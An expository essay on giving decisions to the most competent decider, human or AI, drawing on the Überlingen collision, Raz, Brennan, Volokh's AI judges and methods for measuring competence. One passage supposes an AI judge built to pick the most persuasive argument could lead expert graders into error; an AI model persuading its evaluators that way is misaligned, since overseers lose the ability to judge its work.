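# Giving Decision-Making Authority to the Most Competent, Human or AI

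## What it means to give a decision to the most competent

The competence rule gives authority over each class of decisions to whoever makes them best, whether a person, a group or an AI system. Philosophers have debated versions of it since Plato, mostly with rulers and voters in mind. The question also arises in everyday work once a machine makes some kind of decision better than the people who now make it. An airline, hospital or ministry then has to decide whether its staff may ignore the machine's output or must act on it. Aviation regulators had to settle this for one narrow kind of decision after a collision in 2002.

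### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a delayed Airbus on a second screen. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone line, and he noticed the danger late.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system that international documents call ACAS. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates the time until the closest approach every second. At cruising height, it warns the crew 48 seconds before the closest approach, and at 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

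*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs what followed. The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. As he finished speaking, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing crew to descend. A copilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev pointed out the contradiction, and the instructor pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS advisory, repeated his order. The Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the advisory, and all 71 people aboard died.

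Each crew was doing what its airline had trained it to do, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The Tupolev's operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, although another page prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The international procedures left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes, along with the late instruction and the night staffing in Zurich.

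A similar conflict had nearly destroyed two Japanese airliners in January 2001. In August 2002 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, wrote to its member states about both events. Its letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), cited training guidance from 1997 under which pilots should already have preferred the advisory to the controller. ICAO's governing council adopted a stronger text in March 2003, which applied from that November. The revised wording, in the *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

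Giving authority to either the controller or TCAS would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below the Boeing's original level when they collided, so it would probably have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing crew had also waited for the controller and held their altitude. The FAA concludes that there would have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

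Competence matters in choosing between the airborne system and the controller. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, the airborne system should be trusted first because its data are faster and more accurate than the controller's radar. The Überlingen record supports this. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every twelve seconds, and by the BFU's account the Boeing's descent became visible on it only eight seconds before impact.

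### Authority, advice and effective control

Authority is the standing to make a decision that others must act on, whereas they may ignore advice. The Tupolev manual listed the response to a "climb" advisory under a heading that translates as "Recommendation to the crew", while a controller's instructions were binding in principle. In 2003, ICAO changed the standing of the machine's output. This required no change to the computers, and the output was still called an "advisory".

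*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate must pick a project from a set that includes some very bad ones, and neither knows at the start which is which. Each can make an effort to find out, and the boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who finds out picks her own favourite. A boss who doesn't will do best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests overlap enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, despite having no formal authority. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, that is 72% of cases.

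In Aghion and Tirole's model, also giving the subordinate the formal right to decide encourages him to inform himself, but the boss can no longer stop a choice she dislikes.

Pilots under the revised rule are in much the same position as the uninformed boss. The captain still has formal authority, since ICAO kept the clause preserving pilots' "full authority" and they may decline an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. But a crew at night cannot reliably judge another aircraft's height by eye, as the BFU noted, and has seconds to respond, so the computer has most of the real authority over the direction of the manoeuvre.

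The same can happen wherever a person approves a machine's proposals without the time or information to check them. An organisation can move most of its real authority to a machine without changing its formal rules. Anyone applying the competence rule therefore has to look at who controls the outcome as well as who formally approves the decision.

### The competence rule in five steps

The rule applies to classes of decisions because nobody can establish who is better at a decision that comes up only once. A class is a set of decisions similar enough that performance on some of them predicts performance on the rest. Competence is how well a decider's choices in that class serve the stated goal and stay within the authority granted. Applying the rule takes five steps, each of which has a counterpart in collision avoidance.

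1. **Define the class.** TCAS has authority over vertical escape manoeuvres in the last seconds before a possible collision, and over little else. In the training document attached to its 2002 letter, ICAO marked out the edges. The system gives no orders to turn, and its display of bearings is too inaccurate for pilots to base a turn on. It can issue advisories only against aircraft that report their altitude, and it issues none below about 1,000 feet. Warnings about terrain or windshear take precedence.

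2. **Measure competence.** This needs a goal, here enough vertical distance at the closest approach, and a record of how each candidate serves it. ICAO pointed to operational monitoring programmes in which the system had improved safety in numerous actual events. That is evidence that the system helps, though it falls short of a head-to-head comparison with controllers.

3. **Assign authority.** Someone has to turn the comparison into a rule about whose decision counts, and everyone affected has to know the rule. At Überlingen the two airlines had trained their crews on opposite assignments.

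4. **Transfer it.** A handover needs a start, an end and a change of duties. The British version of the rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, sets out all of these. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to alter the flight path and stops being responsible for keeping the affected aircraft apart. That responsibility returns after the crew reports resuming its clearance, or being about to, and the controller acknowledges the report.

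5. **Review the assignment.** TCAS could already reverse its orders when a crew went the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, and no reversal came. Engineers later changed the logic to allow more reversals, in a version that the FAA dates to 2008.

The rule is easy to apply to TCAS, which runs a fixed algorithm with two basic outputs and has a goal that nobody disputes. Each of these steps is harder for systems that take on open-ended tasks, starting with deciding what belongs in the class.

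### Two rival rules

One alternative to the competence rule is to let humans choose who makes each decision. This is among the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, promoted from 2017. Under the principle on human control, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to pursue objectives that humans have chosen.

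Interviewed for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene found it hard to see what would break this rule, since humans build AI systems and so have in some sense delegated whatever those systems decide. On his reading, people don't mind machines making decisions as long as people have chosen which ones. A walking robot, for example, may decide where to put its feet because someone has agreed to let it. Greene worried about flexible systems. An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the solution must not involve murder or the company's entire budget. Greene asked how anyone can delegate one thing to a machine that can act in open-ended ways without delegating everything.

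The human control rule requires that people decide who gets a decision, but it leaves open who should get it. ICAO's member states could have given priority to either controllers or TCAS and still complied. People who deliberately adopt the competence rule also comply. Unlike the competence rule, however, the human control rule lets people knowingly keep a decision that a machine would make better, or give a machine one that it would make worse.

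The other rival approach assigns authority by the risk of the task. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose three tiers. AI may decide low-risk routine matters such as data entry and basic customer support. On moderate-risk tasks such as content moderation, it may propose decisions under mandatory human supervision. In high-risk uses, including surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it only supports humans, who make the final decision. They add that the human's choice must take effect. If a doctor disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion, the system must let her change it and then act on the change. Some legislatures also reserve particular decisions for people, however well a machine might make them.

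A hypothetical case shows how the three rules differ. A hospital has to decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home. Out of every 10,000 patients, its doctors send home 20 who are having a heart attack. An AI system, tested on comparable patients, sends home 8 and admits no more people unnecessarily than the doctors do. Under the competence rule, the system decides. Under the risk-tier rule, the doctors decide, with the system as an aid, because a mistake can kill. Under the human control rule, either arrangement is acceptable as long as the hospital's management has chosen it.

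If the figures were reversed, so that the doctors missed 8 and the system 20, the competence rule would return the decision to the doctors, and the other two rules would give the same answers as before. At low stakes, the competence rule can favor people where the risk-tier rule favors AI. If the hospital's staff answer routine billing questions better than its AI system does, the risk-tier rule still lets the system answer them, but the competence rule gives the job to the staff, unless the stated goal includes cost.

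Liu and Xu would keep people in charge at the top tier because biased data or an unforeseen situation can lead a system into an irreversible mistake, and because responsibility for what it does must trace back to a person. The first reason is about competence. The 8 in 10,000 might not hold for patients unlike those in the test, and the more lives depend on the figure, the better the evidence for it should be. A defender of the competence rule can accept this and ask for a stricter test. The second reason is harder to answer, because it would still count against the system even if the measurements were perfect.

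Collision avoidance would presumably fall in the top tier, and regulators have required crews to follow the machine since 2003. A supporter of tiers could answer that a pilot still flies the manoeuvre and may refuse a dangerous one. That is a good argument that the pilot keeps formal authority, but a much weaker argument that the pilot keeps real authority.

Some supporters of human control have made it conditional on competence. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative on autonomous systems at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that people need to stay involved until systems can show that leaving people out is usually beneficial. Havens thus puts the burden of proof on the systems but allows that they might meet it.

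### Plato's ship and Mill's extra votes

The rule has its roots in political thought. In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone aboard but short-sighted, a little deaf and ignorant of seafaring. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation and they insist that nobody can teach it. To them, the one person who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds is a useless stargazer. Plato concludes that those who know should rule, but his story also raises a difficulty for that conclusion, because people who lack the skill are badly placed to recognise who has it.

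John Stuart Mill's milder proposal, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), was to give nearly every adult a vote and the better educated two or more. He had no direct test of political judgement, so he suggested relying on skilled or managerial occupations, university degrees, and an examination that even the poorest citizen could sit. He rejected wealth as a criterion because it depends too much on luck. He also held that the extra votes must never let the educated class outweigh everyone else put together.

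Both proposals rank people for government as a whole, whereas the competence rule compares deciders separately for each class of decision. The navigator best able to steer a ship to Corinth has no special claim to decide that it should go there. No one can measure competence without a goal, and in politics people are often arguing about the goal itself. Modern defenders of epistocracy, political rule by those judged more likely to make correct decisions, face that problem as well as Mill's problem of finding a fair test.

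## The case for letting authority follow competence

Several modern arguments for putting the most competent in charge can be applied to one type of decision at a time, unlike Plato's and Mill's. The simplest starts with the people harmed by mistakes.

### The cost of keeping a worse decider

Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year. Its staff get 5% of them wrong, and an AI system tested on the same kind of claim gets 3% wrong. The staff make 5,000 mistakes a year and the system would make 3,000, so leaving the staff in charge costs 2,000 extra wrong decisions a year. If the office takes three years to make up its mind, that is 6,000. The argument for switching has four premises:

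1. In this class, the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and its mistakes are no worse in kind.
2. Each mistake harms someone, such as a tenant who can't pay the rent after a wrongful refusal.
3. Nobody should have to bear an avoidable harm without a good enough reason.
4. No reason for keeping the staff in charge is good enough.

The office should therefore let the system decide. The system does not have to be perfect, because the staff aren't. The law professor Eugene Volokh makes this point about automation in general in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), where he recalls Carl Sagan's remark that no computer program of 1975 was adequate for psychiatric use, but that some human psychotherapists weren't either.

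But the 2,000 is a net figure. If the system fails only on claims that the staff also get wrong, 2,000 people gain and nobody loses. If its mistakes are statistically independent of the staff's, both get the same 150 claims wrong. The system then corrects 4,850 of the staff's mistakes and makes 2,850 new ones. Those 2,850 people would have received the right decision from the staff, so the lower total doesn't help them. The office can reply that everyone who files a claim now runs a 3% risk of a wrong decision instead of a 5% one. That is a good reply as long as the new mistakes don't fall mainly on one group.

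People who distrust the test must deny premise 1, while those who accept the figures and still want the staff to decide must deny premise 4. Anyone who denies premise 4 for the sake of human responsibility, as Liu and Xu would for high-risk decisions, must hold that human responsibility is worth 2,000 wrong decisions a year.

### Raz's service conception

The office can use the error rates to decide whom to put in charge, but they don't explain why a clerk should carry out a decision she thinks is wrong. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes two kinds of authority that an accurate system might have. Theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, and practical authority gives them reasons to act. Cyr then turns to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who gave the best-known account of how anyone acquires practical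 authority.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His "service conception" holds that authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one party normally has authority over a person if she would probably act better on her own reasons by accepting that party's directives as binding than by working from those reasons directly. A pilot, for example, already has reason to avoid collisions. If she avoids more of them by obeying the collision-avoidance system than by judging for herself, the thesis supports obeying it.

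On Raz's view, a directive replaces the reasons the authority was meant to weigh. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The board has already weighed the fun against the risks, so a member who obeys the ban doesn't weigh them again with the ban as one more consideration. The ban replaces only reasons within the board's remit, so even her most trivial reasons outside it still count.

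Suppose the clerk at the benefits office reviews the system's yes-or-no decisions and reverses every one she disagrees with. Unless the system changes her mind, the final answer is always her own, and the error rate returns to 5%. To get the 3% rate, she has to follow the system even when she thinks it is wrong. The exception is any kind of claim she can recognise in advance as one she decides better, which the competence rule would treat as a separate class.

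Raz's independence condition also limits authority to matters where it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. A matchmaking program might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but people would not be obliged to accept its choices, because deciding for oneself is much of the point of marrying.

Applied to a class of decisions, the account comes to this:

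1. The directives come from an attempt to weigh reasons that already apply to the people who must follow them. (Raz calls this the dependence thesis.)
2. Those people act better on their reasons by treating the directives as binding than by judging for themselves.
3. In this class, acting rightly matters more than deciding for oneself.
4. The people concerned can know that the conditions in 2 and 3 hold.

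If all four premises are true, the directives normally bind. Premise 2 compares the authority only with the person who obeys, so two rival authorities could both satisfy it. Under the competence rule, people should then follow the better of the two, since that serves their reasons better. But when people have to coordinate, as the crews over Überlingen did, it can matter more that they all follow the same authority.

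The account fits some people better than others. The clerk's job is to pay those who qualify, and the system helps her do it. A claimant it turns down gets no such help with her own aims, so she needs a different reason to accept the decision, such as a duty to support a fair scheme.

Critics can deny premise 3 for any matter in which they think people should decide for themselves, alone or together. Raz gave them some support when he conceded, in a passage that Placani quotes, that the value of acting rightly and the value of deciding for oneself may be impossible to compare, in which case it is "undetermined" whether one is subject to the authority. Other critics can grant all four premises but argue that political authority also needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz answered them in the 2006 article. According to Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017), Raz gave consent and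 respect for an authority only a marginal role, enough to make the difference for a regime that otherwise just falls short.

### Whether the authority has to be human

Premises 2 to 4 don't mention human beings. Raz compared following an authority to being guided by "technical devices", since in both cases people use their own judgement to decide what to rely on. But this comparison is about the follower's judgement and doesn't show that a device can be an authority.

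Premise 1 is harder for a machine to satisfy. As Kirby reads it, commands must come from the authority's own attempt to assess and weigh the relevant reasons. According to a 2010 summary of Raz's theory of law on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, an authoritative directive must also express "someone's view about what ought to be done". TCAS calculates the time to the closest approach, but nobody would say it has a view about what pilots ought to do. People disagree about whether large language models have views.

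In *The Death of the Legal Author*, Rabanos and Spaić (2026) think that a chatbot's lack of a view need not matter. They argue that chatbots write legal texts without intending anything, and that this is evidence that law can exist without an intention behind it. One of their cases is an act that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted in 2023. A councillor had generated the full draft with a 49-word ChatGPT prompt and had not told his colleagues before they adopted it. The case is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the council still adopted the text and the act may therefore express its view.

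Anyone who wants to give a machine authority on Raz's terms can use the same answer. When ICAO's council told crews to follow the advisory, it weighed the reasons once for all such cases, and the computers apply the result. Each advisory therefore rests on the judgment of an institution run by people. A critic who insists on a human authority has to explain why that judgment does not supply what the machine lacks.

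### Knowing that the system is better

Premise 4 raises more problems. Raz held that people can reliably follow a legitimate authority only if they can know that it is legitimate. They need not have investigated, but a reasonable inquiry would have to confirm its legitimacy, and more important matters require a more thorough inquiry. Kirby finds Raz's writings inconsistent on whether people must also believe that the authority meets the conditions.

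Placani doubts that people can often know that an authority is legitimate. She argues that the normal justification thesis gives a person reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not reason to believe that it is. A person also cannot know that the independence condition holds when the two values it weighs cannot be compared. Raz never fully explains what "right reason" is, so people who disagree about it have no common test of whether an authority helps them conform to it. An authority's directives also replace the considerations that a person would need to re-examine to check whether the directives were right.

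The distinction between belief and acceptance is a minor problem for the competence rule in practice. A pilot who accepts the advisory to climb as binding will climb, whatever she believes about its legitimacy. The lack of a common test is a more serious problem, and an AI system can make it worse. In the hypothetical hospital, doctors wrongly send home 20 heart-attack patients in every 10,000, compared with 8 for the system. A doctor who sees 1,000 such patients a year would expect to miss two, and the system would miss about one. She could work beside it for years without being sure that it was better, and a patient who visits once cannot tell at all, so both have to rely on whoever ran the trial.

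People routinely rely on such testimony about drugs and aircraft, and Raz's "reasonable inquiry" can presumably include reading a trustworthy regulator's report. But Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that empirical verification, trust and aligned interests are often missing when organisations exercise power through computers. If only the company selling the hospital's system had tested it, patients would have poor grounds for believing the figure of 8, even if it were true. On Raz's account, the system could then lack authority even if it were the best decider. Independent testing would therefore help make the system's authority legitimate.

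The missed heart attacks at least come to light eventually. Rost (2026), in the single-author preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent system with power to govern. Rost notes that Raz doesn't ask people to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record, and a large enough gap in ability threatens that too. The extent of the threat probably depends on the decision. People can count collisions under a system that none of them understands, but they would find it much harder to judge its economic policy over thirty years, because they would disagree about what would otherwise have happened.

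### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Raz asks what people gain by obeying. The political philosopher Jason Brennan asks what they may demand of anyone who has power over them. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines three juries that find a defendant guilty. One ignored the trial, another relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted him for being a Muslim. None of these verdicts binds the defendant, Brennan argues, even if he happens to be guilty. It would not help to show that other juries are competent, or that this one decided all its other cases well. His general argument has three premises:

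1. The state forces some decisions on people that can cost them their life, liberty or property, or seriously alter their prospects.
2. People have a right that competent and morally reasonable deciders make each such decision in a competent and reasonable way.
3. Some of those who now hold this power are incompetent or unreasonable.

Leaving the power with them is therefore unjust. Brennan supports premise 2, his "competence principle", by saying that nobody may expose others to undue risk. He compares the bad juries to a doctor who chooses a drug by asking a witchdoctor to read the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be right. Brennan applies the principle to police officers, judges and ministers, and then to voters, whom he would ask to pass an exam.

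Brennan's principle is weaker than the competence rule. He says that incompetence disqualifies people from power, but he expressly does not say that superior competence entitles anyone to it. The philosopher David Estlund's reply to epistocrats, that expertise gives no right to rule, therefore applies to the competence rule but not to Brennan's argument. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, likewise requires that the right people exercise power, however well others might use it. Because Brennan's principle only excludes the incompetent, Rost goes too far in calling superintelligent rule the logical extreme of the case for epistocracy, at least if that case is Brennan's.

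A right to competent decisions might not remove anyone at the benefits office, since staff who get 95% of claims right are very different from a jury that slept through the trial. To defend the competence rule, someone would have to add that a risk is undue whenever a safer decision-maker is available without unreasonable difficulty or expense. That is plausible when the harm is serious and switching is easy and inexpensive. But a critic can accept a right to competent decisions and deny that it includes a right to the best ones available.

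One objection to epistocracy is based on Estlund's requirement of qualified acceptability, that political power needs a justification every qualified point of view could accept. Reasonable people may agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where to draw the line, or suspect that those who pass an exam share some hidden bias. Brennan thinks he could overcome these objections, but for the sake of argument he accepts that they make epistocracy unjust and argues that it is still less unjust than universal suffrage. In his view, excluding people by exam would be about as bad as excluding them by age, whereas letting everyone vote is about as bad as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He admits that nobody knows how well governments would run the exams, and suggests trying them first in a single American state.

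The same requirement would be easier to meet where people agree on the goal, as in collision avoidance. A test of who sets the best budget would depend on a view of what public money is for, and people with a different view could reasonably reject the winner.

### Volokh's judge

Brennan's juries go wrong in how they decide, whatever the verdict. Volokh proposes the opposite test for AI judges: look at what they produce and ignore how they produce it. He presented this in 2019 as a thought experiment, and allowed that a program able to write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity might never exist. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

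1. What people need from a judge is sound, reasoned opinions, so they should assess a judge by those opinions.
2. Experts who don't know which opinions came from a machine can tell whether the machine's are at least as good as those of the judges it would replace.
3. On questions of law, the mark of a good opinion is that it persuades those experts.
4. The court can protect the machine adequately against hacking and similar attacks.

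Volokh proposes a competition he calls the Modified John Henry Test, after the steel-driver in the folk song who beat a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers carry out ten tasks, and a panel of perhaps ten experts grades the results blind. The program passes if it at least matches the average performer. For a seat on the Supreme Court, it must match the average serious candidate, who is usually an experienced appellate judge. Volokh argues that a machine that passes should be eligible to be a judge, once any necessary constitutional changes are in place.

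For most of a court's cases, the competence rule is close to Volokh's standard, although requiring the best decider seems to set a higher bar. The best decider has to be chosen from those who are actually available for the work. If one outstanding judge can hear 200 of a court's 10,000 cases a year, her ability has little bearing on who should hear the other 9,800.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Volokh says that if the panel finds the argument for a result persuasive, its members have concluded that the result is correct. They may be mistaken, and a system built to persuade could be good at causing such mistakes. His design would have the machine construct arguments for each possible outcome and choose the most persuasive one. Persuasiveness measures competence only to the extent that the experts on the panel can spot a bad argument that is well made. Volokh proposes a different test for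 findings of fact.

Other critics reject premise 1. In 2018, Axios's *Can judging be automated?* reported that experts disagreed about whether a machine that emulates a human judge perfectly is good enough if it can't think like one. Brennan would also have to reject the premise, at least as it stands, because a bigoted jury could hire a good writer to produce a persuasive opinion. Volokh could reply that bigotry shows up over many cases. A jury that convicts Muslims whatever the evidence will convict innocent ones, and testers who compare its verdicts across defendants have a fair chance of noticing.

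Volokh would introduce AI judges by promotion, starting with a system that drafts opinions for a human judge. If judges consistently found its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, the court would let it decide cases. By then the system would already have much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, and the promotion would add formal authority. Someone who accepts the drafts but opposes the promotion has to explain what the judge's signature adds. One answer is that a human judge can still refuse to sign, and that the losing party knows who is responsible for the ruling.

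## Measuring competence for a class of decisions

All of these arguments assume that someone can find out who decides better. The benefits office started with error rates of 5% for its staff and 3% for the system. To compare them fairly, it has to choose which cases to use, how to weigh different errors and which people to test, and each choice can change which one does better.

### Fixing the class and drawing the cases

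Suppose the system gets 1% of simple claims and 10% of complex ones wrong, while the staff get 3% and 6% wrong. In a test where nine claims in ten are simple, the system's overall error rate is 1.9% and the staff's is 3.3%. If four in ten of the office's real claims are complex, the system's rate rises to 4.6% and the staff's to 4.2%, so the staff are more accurate.

The office can avoid this mistake by drawing its test cases at random from the claims it receives. It would do even better to treat simple and complex claims as separate classes, if someone can tell them apart before deciding them, because the overall figure combines opposite results for the two. But each split leaves fewer test cases in each class. The office should also leave out claims that the developers used to train the system, since it may reproduce the answers from training.

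### Counting the cost of errors

A loss function assigns a number to each kind of error according to how bad it is. Without one, people tend to count errors, and the count can favour the decider whose errors do more damage overall. Suppose a person and an AI system each decide the same 10,000 cases. The person makes 500 errors with a loss of 1 each, for a total loss of 500. The AI makes 200 errors, but 10 of them have a loss of 50 each and the other 190 have a loss of 1 each, for a total loss of 690.

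This result depends on giving a serious error a weight of 50. The two totals are equal at a weight of 31, so anyone who chooses a lower weight should prefer the AI. People can therefore agree on the error counts and still disagree about who is more competent. An organisation should set the weights before it sees the results, or whoever favours one decider will be tempted to adjust them.

Different errors may also harm different people. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that a loan that goes bad mainly hurts the lender, whereas a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses will rate a very strict loan officer as highly competent.

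### Calibration and the Brier score

Many deciders estimate a probability and then act on it. An estimator is calibrated if the event happens about as often as it predicts, for example in about 20% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%. Calibration matters because the loss function sets the probability at which the decision should change. If the hospital thinks sending home a patient with a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, it should admit anyone whose risk is above 1%. A system that reports 0.5% for patients whose true risk is 2% will send them home, even if it ranks all patients in the right order.

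Calibration alone is not enough. If one benefit claim in ten is fraudulent, an estimator that gives every claim a 10% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated and useless. A proper scoring rule grades probabilities in such a way that forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than their real estimate. The best-known one is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

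*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse.

The estimator that always answers 10% has a Brier score of 0.09. Another estimator answers 1% for four-fifths of the claims and 46% for the rest, and both rates are correct. It is also calibrated, but it has a better score, about 0.058, because it separates suspicious claims from ordinary ones.

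The Brier score does not depend on the hospital's threshold. Reporting 0.5% instead of 2% adds only 0.0002 to the expected score but reverses the decision. Reporting 40% instead of 60% adds 0.04, even though the hospital would admit the patient either way. The score is a useful check on a system's probabilities, but the hospital should choose between deciders by the total loss from their decisions.

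### Choosing the people to compare

The office could compare its system with the average clerk, the best clerk available, or its current process, including checks. If supervisors catch two-fifths of the staff's mistakes before letters go out, the office's error rate is 3%, the same as the system's, so the system is no more accurate. As with Volokh's judges, the fair comparison is with the best arrangement of people available for the whole caseload.

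Reports comparing AI systems with people can leave readers unsure who those people were. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging AI benchmarks, asks developers to explain how they measured human performance and whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, also asks for the number of participants, the uncertainty in their results, and any important differences between the human test and the AI one.

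ARC-AGI-3 shows why it matters which people an AI is compared with. It is a set of turn-based puzzle environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that it tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The median excludes people who got stuck on a level, so Astra was compared with the more successful participants. But nobody had selected those participants for skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't show how Astra compares with an expert.

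The choice of AI system to test matters as much. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, attributes the gap between the systems that papers test and the best available systems to the model's age, its tier within the developer's range, and its configuration. For example, a hospital that tests last year's budget model learns little about this year's best model.

### How many cases it takes

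Small differences need large tests. To separate two deciders with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard approximation for the number of independent cases each must decide is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Comparing accuracies of 95% and 96% takes about 6,700 cases per decider. Comparing the hospital's rates of 20 and 8 missed heart attacks per 10,000 patients takes about 15,000 patients per decider.

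Testing both deciders on the same cases can considerably reduce the number of cases needed to tell which is more accurate. If the 96% decider fails only on cases that the 95% decider also gets wrong, about 800 shared cases are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, sharing cases barely reduces the number.

The cases also have to be independent. The office learns less from ten near-identical claims than from ten unrelated ones. Running one claim through an AI system ten times measures the system's consistency, but still tests it on only one claim.

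Testing for rare disasters takes even more cases. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, because a decider that fails exactly that often would have about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without failing. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 cases. In the earlier example, the AI's ten serious errors in 10,000 cases determined whether it won or lost. A test on 500 cases would have more than a 60% chance of missing such errors altogether.

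Testers should therefore report a range for the difference in error rates, along with which side did better. If the benefits office had tested its staff and the system on separate sets of 1,000 claims and found error rates of 5% and 3%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. On 100,000 claims a year, the system might prevent anywhere from 300 to 3,700 mistakes. The office may want to switch at either end of that range, but it would be wrong to promise 2,000 fewer mistakes.

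### Outcomes that nobody sees

In every case so far, the tester has known the right answer. Often, though, the earlier decision determines whether anyone can learn it, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. D'Amour encountered it as a graduate student while advising a company on using machine learning in microlending. When loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when they had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

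Bail decisions have the same gap. A judge jails or releases a defendant before trial partly by predicting what the person would do if released, and nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted crime risk from the records of past cases. One of their methods for dealing with the gap relied on the fact that cases reach judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

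For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90 and lets the algorithm choose 10 of them to jail, which leaves 80. All 80 were in fact released, so the researcher knows without guessing which of them committed crimes. If 9 did, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. But the comparison covers only decisions to jail more people than the lenient judge did, so it can't test decisions to release someone whom even that judge would have jailed.

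In one of the study's policy simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges were pursuing some other goal that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

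The result was strong evidence that judges ranked defendants poorly, but the exact percentages are less certain. Evaluating any policy that releases people whom judges had jailed requires estimating what those people would have done, and the judges may have noticed something in court that was missing from the records. The study also simulated an algorithm whose decisions always took effect, whereas real judges can override an algorithm.

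Later work shows how much a tester can learn without such estimates. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) propose a trial that randomly determines whether the human decider sees the AI's recommendation. If the outcome depends only on the decision and not on how anyone reached it, the trial measures the difference between humans with and without the AI exactly, even though some outcomes stay hidden. For an AI deciding alone, the trial gives only an upper and a lower limit.

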